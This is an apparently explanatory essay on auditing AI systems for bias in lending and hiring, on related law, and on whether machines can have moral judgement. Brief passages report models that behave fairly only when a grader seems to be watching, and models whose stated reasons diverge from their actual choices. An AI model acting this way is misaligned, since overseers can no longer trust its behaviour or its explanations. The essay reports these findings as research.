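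Each tool had only 12 to 40 questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that BiasLab, their own tool, would need about 1,000 questions instead of 32 to reliably rank models this similar. They also rebuilt the tools rather than running the original software, so their versions may differ from the published ones. Longer tests would make each tool more consistent but wouldn't make different tools measure the same thing. A bank should therefore test a model on its own loan applications, in the format it will use, rather than rely on a general fairness score.

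Refusals complicate the scoring. When the test forced a choice between a man and a woman, Claude Sonnet 4 always declined, on the ground that names alone were not a basis for deciding, though it usually answered when the candidates differed in social class. Declining is arguably the right answer, but it left the model with no score on the gender version of the test. If refusals counted as perfect fairness, a model that always refused would get a perfect score, so Guey and colleagues propose reporting refusals separately.

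### Telling bias from noise

A model can give different answers when rerun on the same application, so auditors need to know how much variation to expect before they attribute a difference to the applicant's name. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentFairBench* how their first draft got this wrong. They had scored each applicant under six names, covering white, Black and Hispanic men and women, and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two runs on an identical application. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which looked like substantial discrimination.

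But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest of six is 2.25 times the average gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent discrimination came from comparing six scores with two. The corrected version compares the spread across six names with the spread across six random draws from the model's own variation.

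The revised study covers 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. Morla and colleagues collected them in June and August 2026 from the Haiku, Sonnet and Fable lines of Claude and from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from July 2024. In a second test, they checked whether the same groups consistently scored higher from one applicant to the next. This happened in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

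In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50 per cent of candidates with white men's names and 65 per cent of those with Black women's names. The ratio is 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring. With only 24 invented candidates, a few different decisions could have raised it above the threshold.

Morla and colleagues found no consistent pattern in lending, but they used only 12 loan profiles, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They expected that asking a model to deliberate more would amplify bias, but it generally did not. Although they built the benchmark to study agents, each test was a single request to a model and no agent took any action, so the results don't show how a system would behave if it searched for records or wrote to applicants by itself.

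*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) audits the newest models in any of these studies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. It compares them with JEV 1.13.0 and Laya, two decision models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. JEV is 24 to 33 times faster than the GPT-6 models and much cheaper, which would appeal to a company screening a hundred thousand applications.

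The team first scored 572 real CVs seven times without changing anything. The table shows how much of the five-person shortlist for each job typically changed from run to run, and how much changed after they added a line giving a name or stating the candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin.

| Model | Shortlist changed by rerunning | Shortlist changed by the added line |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13.0 | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
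| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |

JEV showed statistically significant preferences among groups, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100. Its scores hardly vary, so even a tiny preference is detectable. The GPT-6 models showed no significant preference, but their scores vary so much that a preference of JEV's size could go unnoticed. An auditor who looked only at significance would rate the more predictable system as less fair. The variation also affects applicants, because nearly a third of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist depends on which run the employer uses.

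Consistency isn't enough either. Laya gave identical answers every time, but adding almost any line to a CV lowered its ranking, whichever group the line indicated. Given one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, Laya ranked the suitable one higher 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 63 to 65 per cent for the other three. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names for most groups, so some of the effects they attribute to a group may be due to a particular name.

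In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of hiring tools and found that 75 per cent of the time, the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Suppose a tool's ratio between two groups' selection rates averages 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. If the ratio varies widely from one set of applicants to the next, it will still often fall below 0.8, and the average alone won't show this.

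### What the law makes companies reveal

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law covers employment, so it would not apply to the bank's loan system. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires that they be assessed before use and monitored afterwards. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported.

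Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from answering a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI, the kind of defence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bank tried.

The main American court case on these questions is *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants began in 2023. Workday sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations, and the applicants allege that its screening features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to go ahead. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026) explains that these claims can cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from California.

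Lin also let a cancer survivor with asthma proceed with a disability claim, HR Dive reports. The woman alleges that the software screened for patterns connected with medical leave, treatment and recovery, which would make career gaps a proxy for illness. Lin dismissed a claim that the tools had a disparate impact by race, meaning that they disadvantaged one racial group whether or not anyone intended it. Similar claims about age remain, and in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal against them immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

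The case also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get the evidence. Workday has tested its tools for bias, and the applicants asked to see the data. In May a magistrate judge refused. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the test results. A company that has its lawyers run an audit may therefore learn whether its system discriminates without having to tell the people it screened.

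More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each one switches on and configures the features differently, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them. It also says that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the case contains no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

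## Is this moral education, or only the shaping of behaviour?

A loan system may pass every fairness test the bank runs without anyone knowing whether it has learned what makes a decision fair or only which decisions people approve of. The difference matters in practice because a system that responds to the right considerations should cope better with applicants unlike those in its training records. Most of the philosophical debate about whether machines can do this concerns weapons, but the arguments apply to lending too. Training can plausibly give a system good habits, which is where Aristotle thought moral education begins. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also produce good judgement.

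### The case against machine judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to weapons that would choose their own targets. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. One is about judgement:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can put moral judgement into a code, meaning a complete set of rules for the machine to follow.
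2. Nobody can put moral judgement into a code.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Their other objection grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine might make exactly the decisions a good person would make:

4. To act for a reason, an agent needs attitudes such as beliefs and desires.
5. A machine has no such attitudes, so it cannot act for the right reasons.
6. Other things being equal, it is wrong to leave decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
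7. So there is an objection to using such a machine even if it never makes a mistake.

The words "other things being equal" matter, because Purves and colleagues allow that a machine could make so many fewer mistakes than soldiers that using it would be right overall.

To support step 2, they draw on John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully someone had written it. Applying the bank's written rule about missed payments to the borrower who had been in hospital seemed wrong in this way. They add that even defenders of moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill, thought people need judgement to apply them.

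### Learning without a code

Step 1 is the weak point. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay defending the idea of morally responsible machines, objects that the argument relies on an outdated picture of AI. A program that learns chess by playing becomes sensitive to the safety of its king, although nobody wrote an instruction about it. If a system can pick up moral considerations in the same way, it doesn't matter that nobody can write them down.

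Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained network is a code too, since its parameters and arithmetic amount to a very long list of instructions. That is true, but McDowell's argument concerns rules that a person could draw up and state. It gives no reason to think that billions of numbers set by training must fail in the same way. A stronger claim would be that no mechanical process could match moral judgement. Arandjelović replies in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that the human brain obeys the laws of physics as much as a boiling kettle does. This doesn't prove that a computer could match a brain's judgement, but it means that being a mechanism doesn't by itself rule that out.

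Arandjelović also thinks people fail to codify morality simply because their judgements are inconsistent, but a written rule can fail to capture consistent judgements too. An officer who refuses most people with missed payments but makes an exception for a hospital stay is consistently considering something the rule left out.

Arandjelović quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who replies more cautiously that a weapon doesn't need sophisticated judgement if a conscientious officer uses it only where simple conditions are enough to make an attack permissible. A bank could likewise let its system approve the clear cases and send everyone else to a loan officer, so that no machine refused anybody. The bank would then have to check whether the applicants sent to the slower queue came disproportionately from one group.

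### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, whose suggestion about neural networks led to the experiment on killing and letting die, is a particularist. Particularists hold that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, which is a stronger claim than that moral rules have exceptions. The pleasure an action gives is usually a point in its favour, but if a bully enjoys humiliating someone, his enjoyment makes the act worse. Similarly, an applicant's blindness is a good reason for a bank to treat her differently when it sends her a form, but not when it sets her interest rate.

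The four-weight loan system could never learn a rule like this. Its weight of −0.3 on missed payments lowers the score by the same amount for everybody. To let the reason change direction, somebody would have to add a term for the combination, such as

−0.3 × missed payments + 0.4 × (missed payments × hospital stay)

where "hospital stay" is 1 if the applicant was in hospital at the time and 0 otherwise. One missed payment now costs most people 0.3 points but adds 0.1 for someone who fell behind in hospital, perhaps because the records show that such people caught up as soon as they could. A programmer can write one such term. But ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,013 ways, and a neural network can learn which combinations matter without anyone listing them. If particularism is true, this is a real advantage of learned systems over programmed ones.

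This advantage is limited, though. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pointed out that if reasons counted for an act in some cases and against it in others without any pattern, nobody could learn from past cases how to judge a new one. The same is true of a network, so if training works, there must be some pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. Particularism also makes oversight harder. When an officer refuses an applicant from the South and insists that this case was different, the refusal may reflect good judgement or prejudice. A network's refusal may be just as ambiguous, and the bank can find out which it is only by comparing many decisions.

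### When a fair outcome is enough

The argument about right reasons depends largely on two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. The other is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but obeys every rule. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles the sociopath.

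Burri replies that the sociopath is worrying because only his superior officer keeps him in check. The machine is assumed to make the right decision every time, so it has no tendency to do wrong that needs restraining. Arandjelović adds that few human soldiers could say why their war is just, and doubts that most of them kill for the right reasons either.

Fairness seems to depend on reasons even less than killing does. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child he could easily cheat, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper deserved no moral credit, but the child still paid a fair price. A lottery assigns school places without any reasons, which is part of why parents accept it as fair.

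Motives can still matter to the person affected. If an officer refuses an applicant out of contempt for her race, he wrongs her even if her finances would have led any other officer to refuse. A machine that cannot have attitudes cannot have contempt, so step 5 rules out this kind of wrong as well as acting for the right reasons.

Motives also matter because they affect what someone will do next. The shopkeeper will charge a fair price only while cheating is bad for business. Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking raises the same worry about a model that treats people equally because it expects a grader to be watching. The bank needs to know what its system's good behaviour depends on, whether or not the system deserves praise for it.

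### Railton on ethical sensitivity

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) gives a more hopeful account. It describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect the morally relevant features of situations, actions, people and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. This capacity doesn't require human feelings. A translation program can choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the clumsier "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgic.

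Railton argues that people acquire this capacity mostly by learning, much as they learn to speak. Infants spend months trying to predict what the people around them will do, and they predict better once they represent other people's goals and beliefs as different from their own. By the end of their first year, they use context to distinguish deliberate actions from accidents. In their second year, they try to help strangers who are struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. Moral judgement needs these same abilities, because judging an action requires seeing how it affects someone else and whether any harm was intended.

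Across a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds resist rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. Because children don't simply absorb what adults tell them, Railton doubts that engineers should either program in principles or make machines adopt the preferences of the people they meet. Instead, a machine might start with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, which experience could correct, and learn ethics by working with people on shared tasks.

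This account fits some systems much better than others. A network that predicts repayment from rows of figures doesn't need to represent what a refusal does to a family. A language model learns to predict text full of people's aims, excuses and complaints, so it has far more opportunity to learn what matters to them. But a system can represent someone's interests without giving them weight, as a swindler does. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but answers that communities that cooperate learn more than communities of opportunists. That may be true, but it offers little protection against a single system that represents customers' interests well and uses that knowledge for other ends.

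### How far can anyone trust learned intuitions?

Railton polled students in large lecture classes on versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person. Railton also asked how learning that a roommate had acted this way would affect the students' trust in that roommate.

| Case | How the five are saved | Students who approve | Most common effect on trust |
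|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker | about 80% | None |
| Loop | Divert it onto a loop, where hitting one worker stops it | about 80% | None |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which draws another person onto it | 70–90% | None |
| Beckon | Beckon a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley | 30–40% | Less trust |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley | about 25% | Less trust |

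Some philosophers explained the reluctance to push the man by saying that pushing uses him as a mere means, but the worker on the loop is also used as a means. Some psychologists attributed the reluctance to an emotional reaction against using physical force, but beckoning takes no force. Railton suggests that students are reluctant because they ask themselves what kind of person would do such a thing.

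Over several years of polls, the share of students who approved of programming a driverless car to hit a wall, killing its one passenger to save five pedestrians, rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Railton explains the rise by suggesting that students stopped thinking of the car as a person and started thinking about general rules. The polls were informal, but if he is right, judgments about human actions are partly judgments about character and may not carry over to machines. A bank that trains a system on people's opinions of loan officers could therefore teach it standards that the same people would not apply to a machine.

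The learning process that makes children sensitive to others also teaches them to favour people they see as members of their own group. Railton notes that shared activities can counteract this, but no mechanism guarantees it. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) raise a similar objection to learning by observation. A car that learned by watching drivers would learn what is common, including speeding and tailgating, rather than what is ethical. Serious moral choices are also rare on the road. American drivers caused about one death per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to follow somebody for several lifetimes to see enough such choices. A bank has plenty of decisions for a system to learn from, but if its officers were prejudiced, a system given more of their records would only learn the prejudice more precisely.

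Etzioni and Etzioni conclude that machines hardly need to learn ethics, since the law makes the collective choices and owners can make the rest. This is not enough for lending, because the law forbids discrimination but does not specify which errors a bank should equalise, and the owner has an interest in that choice. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes training a language model first on works of moral philosophy, to give it a threshold that any decision must meet, and then on a particular community's choices. The community could teach the model to favour merit over equality, or the reverse, but the threshold would filter out morally invalid lessons. However, the model would have learned the threshold too, so the bank would have to test it like everything else the model had learned.

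### Good habits and practical wisdom

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, so moral education starts with habit. Children who regularly share and keep promises come to want to do so. A fully virtuous person also has *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when habits and rules give no answer or conflicting ones. In discussing fairness, Aristotle compared this judgement to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

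In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that training could give a machine the equivalent of good habits. They call this "nice teenager level morality" and think no machine can go beyond it. A nice teenager wants to do right but tends to think in black and white. In their example, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums, and then get a chance to see a band you have wanted to hear all your life. The teenager insists that a promise is a promise, while some sensible adults would forgive you for going.

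Their main argument concerns conflicts between values. The bank could train a system on examples of respect for individuals and on examples of fairness between groups. When the two conflict, the system might learn which matters more from further examples, but the ranking in those examples could also be wrong in a new case, and correcting it would require still more examples. Groff and Symons conclude that a machine can assign only arbitrary weights to the values, whereas a wise person can rank them correctly.

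But a wise person does not have an endless supply of higher rules either. On Aristotle's account, she acquired her judgement through long experience. If experience can give a person an ability that she cannot state as a rule, we need more argument to show that training could never give a machine the same ability. Groff and Symons partly settle the matter by definition, since they take *phronesis* to be a power that no program or set of learned responses could amount to. On that definition, even perfect decisions would not show that a machine was wise. Groff and Symons accept that followers of Kant or Mill need not agree. On one recent Kantian approach, AI has no practical judgement, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, supplies a functional equivalent. According to KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, this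 equivalent could let a system form principles of action that take account of morally salient facts.

The testable part of their argument has some support. Language models now readily discuss conflicts like the one about the geraniums, but in *MoReBench* they did worst at weighing considerations against each other. Groff and Symons also warn that a system trained to produce what is normal in its data will be conformist. That is a serious fault in lending, where it was once normal to refuse whole districts. A bank might reasonably trust a well-behaved system with limited judgement to handle routine applications, as long as a wiser person handled the appeals.

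### Competence or imitation?

Recent research on language models makes part of this dispute an empirical question. In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on how to evaluate moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may pass tests of performance by imitating moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Their case for testing competence is practical. According to UAB, the American university where one of them works, they wrote that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

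In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested language models for something close to Railton's ethical sensitivity. They objected that most tests use scenarios in which every detail is morally important, so the model never has to work out what matters. On these standard scenarios, the models generally did better than people without expertise. When the team mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Loan files resemble the second kind of scenario much more than the first.

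*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed 13 models' moral reasoning against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Few people reach the last two stages, but the models overwhelmingly used the language of those stages, regardless of model size or dilemma. Some models argued for one action but chose another. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training taught the models to sound mature without the development that normally comes first, though it acknowledges that its evidence is only correlational.

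The missing stages are weak evidence that a model lacks moral understanding, because a model that learned from adults' writing would skip childish reasoning whether or not it understood adult reasoning. The mismatch between justification and choice is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the finding that models' stated reasons for loan decisions often omit what changed those decisions. In experiments, models that were taught reasons behaved better in unfamiliar situations, which suggests more than imitation, but a few conflicting examples could undo the effect.

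Much of the disagreement is about what "moral" should imply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. If competence also requires concern for others, current models lack it. On the narrower definition, a system could have some competence without being an agent anyone could blame, and training could improve that competence as education improves a student's.

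### Is it like raising a child?

Turing proposed educating a child machine to make it intelligent. Rini (2017) asks in *Raising good robots* whether people should also bring up intelligent machines to share human morality, and describes two views of morality. The "Celestial" view, held by Plato and Kant, is that morality applies to every rational being. Aristotle and David Hume held the "Organic" view that morality grows out of the nature of particular beings, so a different kind of being might have a different morality.

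If the Celestial view is right, machines should follow the true morality even where people fall short of it. Rini imagines a driverless car that drowns your two children to avoid hitting three strangers' children. The car might be right, but people could not tell moral progress from a malfunction, because ethics has no clear measure of success like winning a game of Go. The Organic view has a different problem. A machine trained to think as people do might one day ask why its makers gave it a morality that suits human nature instead of its own. They would have to admit that they did it because it was useful to them.

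Rini proposes treating such machines as parents treat teenagers. The machines would start with human norms, and people would argue with them instead of reprogramming them. Their morality could diverge from ours as long as they could give intelligible reasons, meaning reasons that someone could see as morally motivating without agreeing with them. People would step in only to prevent obvious, immediate harm.

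This may suit the reflective machines Rini has in mind, but it would be a bad policy for a bank. In the loan audit, Claude Sonnet 4 gave intelligible reasons both for refusing the janitor and for approving him once his stated ethnicity had changed. Unfair refusals also rarely cause obvious, immediate harm. Etzioni and Etzioni would be horrified by anyone who rewired a person's brain, but they see nothing wrong with reprogramming a machine that harms people, because it is an unfeeling tool. If some machines turned out to be capable of suffering, that argument would no longer cover them, but applicants would still be entitled to standards they can understand and challenge.

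The comparison with parenting is more useful when it focuses on the parents. *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (Croeser and Eckersley, 2019) applies it even to simple classifiers, whose developers choose data, look at the results and train again. Parents know their children will encounter racism and may learn to repeat it, so they prepare them. Croeser and Eckersley think developers should likewise expect data to be as flawed as the world it comes from, especially when it describes places the developers don't know well. They also want the people who collect and curate data to get more credit in AI research.

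Other parts of the comparison fail. Croeser and Eckersley point out that a child who learns a lesson remains the same person, while retraining a model may discard much of what the earlier version had learned. They take this as a reason to retrain carefully if machines ever become conscious. For a loan system, this difference is mostly convenient, because the bank can restore last month's version if the new one is worse. Parents also hope that their children will eventually make their own decisions and answer for them. A bank has no such hope for its loan system and should not plan to supervise it less over time.

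### Who answers for a decision that nobody wrote?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully foresee or control what it does, and the machine itself cannot properly be blamed, so there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons and found good reasons not to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

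MacIntosh (2017) thinks robots add little that is philosophically new, because law and morality already deal with people who delegate to someone they don't directly control, such as a police officer on patrol or a lawyer in court. But a machine has nothing comparable to the licence a lawyer can lose for behaving badly. The Gradient's essay proposes building machines with a functional version of guilt, which would lead them to revise their representations when people blame them. In an experiment it cites, a robot called Robovie wrongly denied players their win in a game, and 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. People's willingness to blame robots is an opportunity, but it is also a risk, because a bank would like its customers to blame the software instead of the bank.

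A better reply is that the gap is smaller than it looks, because people can be responsible for harm without foreseeing every detail. Arandjelović notes that someone who shoots another person in the head is responsible even though they cannot predict which parts of the brain the bullet will damage. No one at the bank could have predicted that a particular applicant from the poor district would score 0.47, but everyone in the business now knows that a system trained on past loans may penalise a district and that paired tests can reveal it. Directors who never ordered those tests are to blame for the refusals they would have prevented. The military ethicist George Lucas, quoted by the Blog of the APA, similarly says of weapons that morality and legality are the responsibility of the whole system, not just its machine parts.

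This leaves unfairness that no reasonable test would have found, and it may be wrong to blame anyone for it. The applicant still needs a remedy, and the law can provide one without finding fault. The Gradient discusses John Danaher's suggestion that officers who order the use of autonomous weapons should be strictly liable for any improper harm that results, even if they took every precaution. Blaming an officer who did nothing wrong could make him a scapegoat, but requiring a company to compensate people is much easier to justify. The bank chose to use the system and profits from it, so it should reconsider the application and pay for the loss, even if nobody there could have known the system was unfair.
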